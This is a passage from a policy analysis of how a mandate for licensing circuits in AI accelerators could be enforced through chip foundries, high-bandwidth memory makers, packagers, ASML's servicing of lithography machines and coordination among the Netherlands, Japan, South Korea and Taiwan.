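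The existing rule also has a gap for companies that make chips they designed themselves. BIS uses "front-end fabricator" to mean a company that makes chips designed by someone else. Intel designs accelerators as well as making and packaging chips, so it would not fit that definition when making its own designs. Google or Tesla could be in the same position if it built its own factory. A mandate would have to bind any company that makes the chips, including one that makes its own. For American factories supplying American data centres, it would also need a domestic statute, because export law cannot replace one.

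## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as points of control

A government could also impose a mandate on the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or on the companies that package accelerators. Either could catch designs that the foundry had missed.

### Why accelerators need fast memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. A model with 30 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes (GB). An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its HBM, so reading the whole model takes about 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 60 billion in all, which the H100 could finish in 0.06 milliseconds. If it served one user at a time, its processor would spend more than 99% of the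 time waiting for data.

Data centres reduce this waste by serving many users together, because the accelerator can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. In this example, arithmetic would become the limit at about 300 users. In practice, memory often remains the limit above that number, because the accelerator must also store and read a separate record of each conversation. Training depends more on arithmetic because it handles many tokens at once, but it must store much more data for each parameter.

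HBM is fast because it has many connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before the newest, HBM4, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Its peak bandwidth is therefore 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8, or about 1,229 GB a second. LPDDR5X, the memory in many phones and laptops, is slightly faster per connection, but a typical chip has 64 connections or fewer, so it would take about 14 such chips to match one stack.

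### Making the stacks and joining them to the processor

To make a stack, the manufacturer thins 8 or 12 DRAM dies, etches thousands of holes through them and fills the holes with metal. It then bonds the dies one above another on the base die. One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 97% chance of working, about 69% of 12-layer stacks will work. At 89% per layer, only about 25% will.

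The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports yields, or shares of usable chips, close to those results, at about 70% for SK hynix and 20–30% for the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Actual yields depend on more than the number of layers. But by this arithmetic, raising the success rate per layer from 89% to 94% would nearly double CXMT's output of usable stacks, so it could catch up faster than its yields suggest.

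In TSMC's CoWoS process, the chips sit on a thin shared layer, called an interposer, that carries the wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator uses CoWoS to join two large processor dies to eight HBM3E stacks, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* explains. Intel's rival method, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges set into the base beneath the chips.

### Three memory makers and one dominant packager

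Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 15% to 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, mostly at SK hynix's expense. Chen (2026), in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*, reported in June that Samsung could take the lead in 2027, but Bernstein's later estimate suggests it already has. Nvidia's chief executive also said in June that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had all qualified to supply HBM4 and were producing it, according to 김 (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*. A large buyer can therefore switch between them, so buyers could evade a mandate that left out any one of them, even Micron.

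Packaging is more concentrated. The research firm DIGITIMES expects companies to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027 and TSMC to package 85.8% of them, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Other companies would package the remaining 3.7 million or so.

TSMC is struggling to meet demand for CoWoS. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware put capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites a Taiwanese press forecast of slower growth, from 130,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028.

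Work is moving to other companies because of the shortage. DIGITIMES expects two large contract assembly and test companies, ASE and Amkor, to expand their capacity for similar packaging by the end of 2027, ASE to 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor to 20,000. Most of their growth comes from AMD and Nvidia server processors, but some custom accelerators are also moving away from TSMC's packaging lines. Amazon plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google plans to use it for a TPU in 2028.

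### The export control on HBM

In December 2024 BIS began to control HBM as a separate product. The rule covers any stack whose memory bandwidth density, which is its bandwidth divided by its area, is above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. An HBM3E stack with an area of about 120 mm² has a density of about 10 in the same units. BIS stated that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density over total bandwidth because a designer could easily have avoided a limit on total bandwidth by using more, smaller stacks.

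Sellers need an export licence to send high-bandwidth memory stacks to China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies from those places that operate elsewhere. By default, BIS refuses a licence if the buyer is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent company. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea.

The HBM control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. BIS regulates the finished chip under its accelerator rules instead, so HBM can legally enter China in a chip that falls below their performance limits. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that traders were exploiting this gap by attaching HBM stacks to simple processors with weak solder, so that buyers could remove the stacks.

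In January 2025 BIS widened its definition of advanced memory to include DRAM dies with more than 3,000 vertical connections, which brought factories making dies for HBM under its restrictions on chipmaking tools. A temporary general licence lets some American and allied companies keep using Chinese plants to make products for customers elsewhere. For HBM, it expires on 31 December 2026.

### What the control has done

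Chinese companies prepared for the control by stockpiling memory. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight each. SemiAnalysis later predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators.

The forecast for CXMT now looks too high. In late October 2026 the company was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E, and in tests its stacks performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume. In March Huawei launched an accelerator card with 112 GB of HBM of its own design, but it has not said who makes the memory.

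CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a finished stack, a year's output would supply 45,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. If it is a wafer with about 500 dies, the plant could supply roughly ten times as many accelerators, even with 12-layer stacks and a yield of 25%.

Prices suggest that the control is working. The Standard reports, citing people who spoke to Reuters, that Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have also raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs have gone up. These increases are weaker evidence than the premium on unofficial HBM, because memory is scarce everywhere. SK hynix said in its third-quarter earnings call that some customers outside China were accepting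 shorter stacks to get more of them.

China's government also appears to see the shortage as a problem. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal.

It is less clear how much the control has encouraged Chinese production. CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before BIS acted. But the company's gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026, so it gives up a lot of profit on every wafer it moves from ordinary memory to low-yield HBM. It has a much better reason to make that move when customers cannot legally buy from SK hynix.

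Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* cites people familiar with CXMT who say it is three to five years behind the leaders. The gap in launch dates is about two years, since SK hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024. The longer estimate is more realistic for large-scale supply, because CXMT still has to raise its yields.

### What memory makers could enforce

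Under a mandate, the three memory makers could sell HBM only for accelerators with certified licensing circuits, but they would not have to inspect the circuits themselves. They usually know which accelerator their memory is for, because a memory maker and a chip designer normally test a stack with a new processor before large-scale production.

BIS has already written a procedure that a mandate could copy. Its licence exception for less powerful HBM, with a density below 3.3, requires the chip's designer to buy the stacks directly and the seller to ship them straight to the packager. If the packager is not from the United States or an allied country, it must return the finished chips to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. The seller must investigate any discrepancy above 1% before shipping more, and report it to BIS within 60 days if it remains unexplained.

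A pause would need stricter accounting. If one per cent of a million stacks went unaccounted for, that would be enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each. That is well above the 758 H100s that could reach the amount of training banned by the draft treaty in about 15 days.

Memory makers could also build the lock into the stack. Samsung makes the base die for its HBM4 on its own 4 nm process, as 박 reports, and SK hynix has turned to TSMC for the same part. A base die made on an advanced process could have room for a licensing block that stopped passing data to the processor when its allowance ran out. The block could meter memory transfers, one of the measures O'Gara and colleagues suggest. This would be especially useful against a custom chip with a hidden bypass, because the processor's designer would not control the lock.

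No company appears to have designed such a block. It would have to work without slowing the memory or adding much heat to a stack that is already hard to cool. It also would not affect the millions of stacks already in storage.

### What packagers could enforce

A packager handles the finished product. Testers already have to switch on and test every accelerator after packaging, which takes three to four times as long for Blackwell as for Nvidia's previous generation. They could also check that each chip does not compute without an operating licence. This test would cover every unit, whereas a foundry's certifier would take apart only a few samples. It would also detect a licensing block that someone had disabled with a fuse after the foundry finished its work but before the test.

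The packager could also add a security component, such as the second processor in Aarne and Petrie's design. But a separate component can enforce licences only if the accelerator depends on it, for instance for power or data. The designer would have to cooperate, so a packager could not fit a reliable lock to an ordinary accelerator.

Packaging also gives US export law a way to reach some American chips. TSMC's Arizona factory can make advanced processors, but TecnoAndroid reports that it has to fly the wafers to Taiwan for packaging. Because those shipments are exports, BIS could try to require licensing circuits as a condition of allowing them, even for accelerators that will return to American data centres. It could try the same with HBM shipped from South Korea to Taiwan. These conditions would face the same legal objection as BIS's other indirect ways of reaching domestic chips, and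 TSMC's plans to package chips in Arizona would eventually remove the need for the flights.

The three stages compare as follows:

| | Foundry | Memory maker | Packager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main suppliers** | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | TSMC, with ASE, Amkor and Intel expanding |
| **What the supplier can check** | The circuit layout | Who designed the accelerator and how many stacks it uses | Whether each finished chip stops without a licence |
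| **How a buyer could replace it** | Slowly, by developing an advanced manufacturing process | Within a few years if CXMT improves, or sooner with stockpiles and other kinds of memory | Fairly quickly, because outside packagers are already adding capacity |

The foundry remains the best place to impose the requirement, because a certifier can examine the layout there. Memory and packaging would be most useful for counting accelerators and testing each one. If TSMC both made and packaged a chip, the packaging check would need an outside inspector to be independent.

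### Accelerators without HBM

A mandate on HBM would encourage designers to use other kinds of memory. Some chips that only run models already use LPDDR5X, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a chip with a 512-bit memory bus could read about 683 GB a second, so the 60 GB model would take about 88 milliseconds per token, almost five times as long as on an H100. That is slow for a busy commercial service but good enough for many other purposes.

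Graphics memory comes closer to the speed of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, more than half the H100's speed, but it holds only 32 GB, so the model would have to be split between two cards that exchange data.

Other designs keep the model in fast memory on the processor. Cerebras, an American company, makes a wafer-sized chip with 44 GB of this memory. That design avoids the memory makers, but TSMC manufactures it, so a foundry mandate would still apply. An early chip from Groq, another American company, avoided both HBM and the newest process nodes. GlobalFoundries made it at 14 nm, but it held only 230 MB, so the 60 GB model would need about 260 chips.

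Designers can also bond DRAM directly onto the processor, as a company called PieceMakers does. China may be well placed to try this because its largest flash memory maker, YMTC, has bonding technology good enough that Samsung licensed the patents in 2025.

These alternatives make HBM a poor point of control for running models. They matter less for training, because large training chips such as Huawei's Ascend series still need HBM. A developer could train on thousands of weaker chips, but would lose time moving data between them.

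### How HBM compares with lithography

CXMT makes its DRAM without EUV machines, so withholding EUV has not kept China out of HBM. CXMT's immediate difficulty is producing enough working stacks. Refusing to sell HBM can also take effect within months, once a chip designer's inventory runs out, whereas a factory can keep printing chips for many years with lithography machines it already owns. But a buyer can hide thousands of memory stacks in a warehouse much more easily than it can smuggle in a lithography machine the size of a bus.

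The best evidence that HBM is a stronger point of control than lithography would be finished Chinese processors sitting unused for lack of memory after the stockpiles ran out. CXMT's yields would also have to stay low through 2027, when it plans to expand production. If yields rose above about 50%, or a developer trained a leading model on accelerators without HBM, lithography would be the more durable point of control.

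## Lithography tools: servicing and remote disablement

A chip factory can use a lithography scanner, which projects circuit patterns onto wafers, for decades, but only if somebody maintains it. ASML usually maintains its scanners itself and still supports ones it built thirty years ago. A government that could stop this maintenance would have some power over factories that had already bought all the scanners they needed.

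### What a scanner needs after the sale

Scanners need regular calibration, replacement parts, software updates and repairs, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Toolmakers generally keep engineers inside their major customers' factories to do this work, as The Asia Business Daily's *US Plans Tailored Controls on China* explains. ASML's chief financial officer confirmed in July 2024 that it still had staff in its Chinese customers' plants. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint contracts.

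Calibration matters because each new layer of a chip has to line up with the ones below it to within a few nanometres. Vibration, heat and worn parts all increase the alignment error, which engineers call "overlay". Overlay is a particular problem for Chinese factories because they make advanced chips without EUV. They split each very fine pattern into several DUV exposures, and every extra exposure is another chance of misalignment.

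A poorly maintained scanner may therefore keep running while it spoils more chips. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. If a chip needs 40 critical exposures and each has a 97.7% chance of success, about 39% of the chips will work. If the success rate falls by one percentage point, to 96.7%, only about 26% will work, and the factory would lose a third of its output even though all its machines were still running.

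Without servicing, EUV machines would fail sooner than DUV machines. They need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg in 2024. Lithos Graphien, a pseudonymous industry veteran, writes in *Lithography* that ASML's immersion scanners, its best DUV machines, can often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a spare part.

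Estimates of what would happen next are rough. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields in Chinese factories would fall within 12–18 months, but it gives no source. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg* predicts that production would not stop immediately, because the factories have trained staff, maintenance procedures and stocks of parts. There appears to be no public record of an advanced DUV factory that lost all ASML support, so people outside the industry can say little more than that the decline would probably take months or years.

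### Refusing sales and withdrawing service

The oldest form of pressure is refusing to sell new machines. The Netherlands has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019 and has restricted its best DUV machines since 2023. But these rules do not affect machines that Chinese companies already own. Those companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). By one estimate, China now has at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

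Withdrawing service would affect those machines. The Dutch government already has much of the legal power to do this. In answers to parliamentary questions, trade minister Reinette Klever said that since September 2023 ASML has needed export licences for specially designed parts, software and technology used to service its most advanced scanners (Dassen and Klever, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*). The government extended the requirement to some older scanners a year later. Lithos Graphien had argued that Dutch licences cover only goods, not the engineers' work. That may be true of labour alone, but an engineer could not do much for a modern scanner without controlled parts, software or technical information.

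Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the Netherlands would let some of these licences lapse at the end of the year (cited in van Gerven 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Evertiq predicted that the machines would become inoperable from 2025. But Klever told parliament that officials would judge each application separately and that needing a licence did not mean being refused one. The *Financial Times* reported that ASML can still provide basic maintenance, but not upgrades that would greatly improve a machine's performance (cited in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*). The Chinese machines have therefore kept running with ASML's help, and Evertiq's prediction remains untested.

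US officials have mostly wanted to withhold the servicing that Chinese companies cannot do themselves. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls, said he was pushing allies to stop servicing "key components", according to TrendForce's *US Reportedly Targets Key Chip Manufacturing Equipment* (2024). The Match Act would originally have blocked ASML from servicing many machines in China. Eastland reports that the version agreed in December 2026 would instead require companies to get US permission first.

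### The reported remote shutoff

Disabling a machine remotely would be much faster than letting it wear out. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) reported that the two companies could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. The full article, which TechCentral republished, says that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. Bloomberg's sources said ASML could force a shutoff as part of its regular servicing and updating of its EUV machines.

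All of these sources were anonymous. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Bloomberg also quoted Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that an invasion would make his factories "non-operable". His remark would be true if the machines were shut off remotely, but equally true if the factories only lost their foreign parts and engineers.

Neither company appears to have confirmed the shutoff since. The most relevant later evidence comes from a 2026 dispute, when US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines had reached China. In a document circulated in Washington, ASML said 314 EUV machines were in use and 26 were out of service, with none in China. It also said it could automatically detect any "loss of connectivity" and that customers could not move a machine without its help, according to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration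 suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. US officials said they had evidence that ASML had sent EUV-related equipment to China, but they would not show that evidence. ASML denied sending any such equipment.

The document is good evidence that ASML can monitor its EUV machines. The machines' connection to ASML makes remote disablement more plausible, but the document does not confirm that ASML can switch them off.

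There is also no public evidence that ASML can disable the DUV machines in China. Bloomberg's sources described the shutoff only for EUV. Lithos Graphien suggested in 2024 that ASML might use a remote software update to worsen a DUV scanner's overlay until it met the export limit, much as Nvidia made slower chips for China. This was speculation about a compromise that would let ASML keep its customers. Chinese engineers might be able to reverse the change.

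Even if a DUV shutoff exists, a factory that anticipated its use could disconnect its scanners from outside networks. The reported EUV shutoff, like an "off" signal sent to a chip, works only if the signal reaches the machine. But if TSMC disconnected an EUV machine, ASML would notice and could stop sending parts. A lithography machine that needed a new signed permission every week would be harder to keep running in secret, but ASML is not known to have built one.

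### From the factory to the chip design

A government could use its power over servicing to control which chips a factory makes:

1. The government allows ASML to service each advanced factory for a limited time, perhaps a year.
2. In return, the factory agrees to print accelerators only from layouts that an independent certifier has approved.
3. An inspector finds that the factory has made accelerators without working licensing circuits.
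4. The government suspends its permission. ASML withdraws its engineers and stops supplying parts and software.
5. The factory's yields fall until it stops making the unlicensed chips and the government restores service.

ASML could carry out the fourth step but not the third. Its engineers service the scanners, but ASML says it cannot access customers' proprietary data. A laboratory might catch the factory by buying a finished chip and taking it apart, as TechInsights did with Huawei's Ascend 910B, but by then millions of similar chips might be in use.

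Losing service would also take a long time to hurt a DUV factory. Suppose a plant used 5,000 wafers a month for large accelerators, with 60 dies on each wafer and a yield of 40%. It would make 120,000 working dies a month. If its scanners ran for a year without service before yields started to fall, it could make more than 1.4 million working dies in that time. The eventual loss would be a serious penalty for a company that wanted to stay in business, but it would come too late to help a pause.

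The loss would affect an EUV factory much sooner, but the threat might be too large to use. Nobody would believe that a government would shut down TSMC, and with it much of the world's supply of new phones and servers, over one customer's design. A government could more credibly threaten to delay TSMC's next scanner or withhold service from a single production line. TSMC would probably comply with a mandate anyway, as it does with US export rules.

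Servicing could matter more if a country tried to leave a treaty. Aarne and Petrie warn that a country that makes its own advanced chips could omit the required device, but no country can currently make chips at the newest process nodes without ASML's EUV machines. US export law barely reaches Intel's factories or TSMC's Arizona plant when they supply American customers, but the Netherlands could in principle hold even the United States to an agreement by refusing to service the machines there. However, ASML makes its EUV light sources in San Diego, so the US government could quickly put pressure on the Netherlands in return.

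### Whether the threat is believable

Carrying out a threat to withdraw service from Chinese factories would cost ASML less than its total sales there suggest. ASML expects 20% of its revenue to come from China in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Most of its China revenue comes from new machines. The usual estimate of its service revenue there is $1–1.5 billion, which would be roughly 3–4% of its total 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

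ASML's chief financial officer has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. These estimates probably include lost sales, since a factory has little reason to buy a machine that nobody is allowed to service. A narrower ban would cost ASML less. In April 2024 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said that restrictions on servicing some high-end machines would not significantly affect the company's long-term finances because they would hit only a few factories (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*).

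The US government has accepted losses of this kind for an American toolmaker. Applied Materials had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers and lost $400 million in revenue in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce. With ASML, the United States would be making the threat, but the losses would fall on a Dutch company.

The number of DUV machines in China makes a threat against all of them less credible. China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, so a general withdrawal of service would hurt manufacturers far outside AI. A government could avoid most of this damage by cutting off only the plants that make accelerators. But Lithos Graphien notes that restricted and unrestricted scanners share most of their spare parts. Unless ASML tracked where each part went, a company could order parts for an ordinary plant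 and move them to an advanced one.

Beijing could also punish companies that comply. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026) adds that China plans a list of foreign organisations and people who help enforce such measures. ASML would be easy to punish because it has staff and a repair centre in China.

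Even a credible threat might not persuade a Chinese factory to adopt the mandate. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which Beijing regards as a way to escape American control. Beijing would be very unlikely to let SMIC add circuits that gave an outside authority power over those chips just to keep ASML servicing its machines. The offer would be more attractive under a treaty in which China shared control of the operating licences.

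If Washington stops the servicing of tools in Chinese factories now to keep them from making AI chips, it cannot later threaten to withdraw servicing to make them include licensing circuits. The permission requirement in the revised Match Act would therefore be more useful for a mandate than the original ban, if officials were willing to grant permission to factories that complied.

### After the American engineers left

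The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when new US rules stopped Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that within days Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had started or were preparing to pull staff out of YMTC. Support for YMTC's installed machines stopped, as did installation of new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* predicted that YMTC would eventually have to cut or even stop production if its own employees could not install and repair the machines.

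The engineers' departure did not cripple YMTC or SMIC. Four years later, YMTC is still in business and preparing to expand. In 2023, SMIC made the advanced processor in a Huawei phone, using older ASML scanners and machines from two American suppliers.

But the withdrawal was only partial. SemiAnalysis found that Lam could legally sell an advanced Chinese factory an etching chamber made in Malaysia, as long as no Americans helped make, sell, install or service it. The three American companies mainly make etching, deposition and inspection equipment, and ASML's engineers remained in Chinese factories. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of what happens when factories lose some American service than of what would happen if they lost ASML.

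SMIC's later troubles may better indicate the cost. In early 2025 an accident during annual maintenance reduced its yields and the precision of its production. Newly installed machines also performed worse than expected. SMIC forecast that revenue would fall by up to 6% in the following quarter, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expected the effects to last another four to five months, according to GMT8 Press' *SMIC International* (2025).

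Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* links the accident to the US servicing ban, on the grounds that SMIC's engineers lacked formal qualifications for some of the work. The link is possible, but Zhao did not blame the ban in the remarks reported, and maintenance accidents can happen at any factory. If the article is right, losing American service contributed to several months of lower yields and a modest loss of revenue. SMIC's factories were still running at nearly 90% of capacity.

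### How long the lever could last

Chinese factories are already using independent engineers to work on ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the factories have bought better wafer stages, optical parts and sensors through secondary markets, some of them from machines dismantled abroad. The engineers, who include former lithography specialists, install these parts. They both maintain and improve the scanners, work that ASML may do only within narrow limits. TrendForce doubts that outsiders can fully replace ASML on its best machines, because they lack its proprietary software and settings.

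Cutting off service might help Chinese companies learn how ASML's machines work. *Lithography* argues that Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, would probably take over servicing them. It could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and collect data from machines in daily use. ASML would also lose the income and the some knowledge of its customers' activities that its presence provides. This argument suits ASML's commercial interests, but the trade in upgraded parts suggests that the danger is real.

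China has also begun making DUV scanners. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported this in July 2026. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) gives the planned output as five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong as the first buyers. "Mass production" overstates the scale, since the 25 planned scanners would equal about 7% of the DUV machines China already has.

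Chinese scanners may also work poorly alongside ASML's machines. Every scanner has slight optical and mechanical differences, so layers printed on different makers' machines are harder to align. Hardwareluxx notes that Nikon's immersion scanners can compete with ASML's on their own but are difficult to fit into a production line built around ASML's. Chinese scanners would have the same problem in existing factories, though less so in a new factory that used them throughout.

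China has made faster progress in chipmaking equipment as a whole. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China has grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. American Affairs (2026) describes making this equipment at home as Beijing's top industrial priority. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* argues that China has moved more slowly in chipmaking tools than in electric cars mainly because the tools are much more complex. Lithography tools are among the most complex, so they are likely to be among the last that China can fully replace.

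Even if work began in January 2027, CNAS's estimate implies that the secure licensing circuits needed for a mandate would not be ready until mid-2028 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2031. By then China could have several years' experience of building DUV scanners and maintaining ASML's, so losing ASML's service would probably worry its factories much less than it would today.

China will probably take longer to produce its own EUV machines. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* recounts a December 2025 Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a prototype in a project led by former ASML engineers. According to Reuters, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. China would then still have to make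 the machine reliable enough for a factory and build it in quantity. Foundries outside China will probably depend on ASML for EUV well into the 2030s, since they would have to wait until a Chinese machine had been shown to work in production and then be willing to trust it.

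## Getting the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to act together

A mandate would need the cooperation of at least four governments besides the American one. Taiwan has authority over TSMC, South Korea over Samsung and SK hynix, and the Netherlands over ASML. Japan has authority over Nikon, Canon and a group of less famous companies that supply advanced factories with machines and chemicals. All four trade heavily with China and have joined American controls on it to very different degrees.

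### Why the old forum does not serve

Governments already coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which was founded in 1996 and has 42 members. The members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, and then write those lists into their own laws. But they act only by consensus, and Russia, a member, has blocked many proposed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, is not a member. Under its founding document, the arrangement also will not be directed against any state, so it is a poor place to agree on controls aimed at China.

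Governments have instead used two looser arrangements. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on chipmaking tools, and each then wrote its own rules. For other technologies, such as quantum computers, friendly governments have begun copying one another's controls without waiting for Russia to agree. BIS encouraged this in September 2024 by waiving some of its export licence requirements for countries that adopted equivalent controls.

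Neither arrangement has common inspectors or a way to settle disputes. That is tolerable when each government only has to refuse export licences, but under a mandate they would all have to accept the same certified circuits and agree on whose public key goes into them.

### The Netherlands and Japan

Dutch export rules cover ASML's EUV machines, its immersion DUV scanners and much of what its engineers need to service them. Since April 2025 the rules have also covered some measuring and inspection equipment. IO+ reports that the Dutch government has refused to replace its case-by-case licensing with the blanket restrictions Washington wants. A complete break with China, which provides about a fifth of ASML's revenue, could cost the company $9 billion in sales, according to the highest estimate IO+ cites.

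Japan's position is less visible because it is spread over many products. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop them in EUV production lines, and Japanese companies supply most of that material. In July 2023 Japan began requiring individual export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, except when the buyer is in one of 42 friendly countries and territories. China was the obvious target, though the rules do not name it. Japan added more items in 2024, including some microscopes for examining chips.

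Japan, like the Netherlands, still mostly allows its companies to service chipmaking tools in China. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips, while their American competitors may not. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Other Japanese industries have also lobbied for caution. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately warned officials that Beijing might respond to new chip controls by cutting off minerals that carmakers need.

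### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In 2024 the United States reportedly asked South Korea to restrict exports of chipmaking tools and technology, but the South Korean government does not appear to have adopted controls on China comparable to the Dutch or Japanese ones. Its companies instead follow the American rules that apply to them.

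Seoul's reluctance is understandable because Samsung and SK hynix have very large factories in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. According to industry estimates from recent years, these plants make roughly 30–40% of each company's output of the relevant type of memory.

Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China need American machines, so they depend partly on American permission. From 2023, an exemption let both companies bring in tools without asking each time. Washington ended it on 31 December 2025 and gave them annual export licences for 2026 instead, as Techzine's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK Hynix temporary leeway in China* reported. They will need new permission for 2027, which gives the United States a regular opportunity to ask for something in return.

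But Washington also wants Korean investment. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Washington was withholding approval for American equipment at SK hynix's factory in Dalian, China, while the company considered a $45 billion flash memory investment in New York. SK hynix had to decide before a tax incentive expired at the end of the year. Washington may lose the New York investment if it is too strict about the Dalian factory.

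Taiwan has been the most willing of the four to restrict China, partly because it treats China as a military threat. In December 2023 it put manufacturing technology for chips at 14 nm and below on a list of protected national technologies. In June 2025 it added Huawei, SMIC and about 600 other organisations from several countries to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a government licence to supply them.

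The listing changed little for TSMC, which had stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020, but it mattered more for smaller suppliers. In 2023 Bloomberg found that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build Huawei-linked chip factories in China, and those companies now need permission to export any goods to Huawei or SMIC.

Taiwan does not agree to everything the United States asks for, however. In 2025 it rejected a proposal by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick that each country make half of the chips America needs. Taiwanese leaders regard the island's chip industry as one reason the world would care about an invasion. China and Hong Kong also bought almost a third of Taiwan's exports in 2024, so Beijing could do great harm to Taiwan's economy without using force.

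### The Match Act

Many members of Congress think the allies have moved too slowly. The Match Act, introduced in both chambers in April 2026, would give toolmaking countries a deadline to adopt controls as strict as America's. If they missed it, the United States would impose its own controls on their companies. The House committee's version, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), works as follows:

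1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, US officials identify the tools that China cannot match in quality and quantity, and the Chinese factories that need controls.
2. Negotiations with the allies begin immediately. Officials report to Congress on their progress after 120 days.
3. By day 240, officials must either certify that every toolmaking ally has equivalent controls or name those that do not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking concrete steps.
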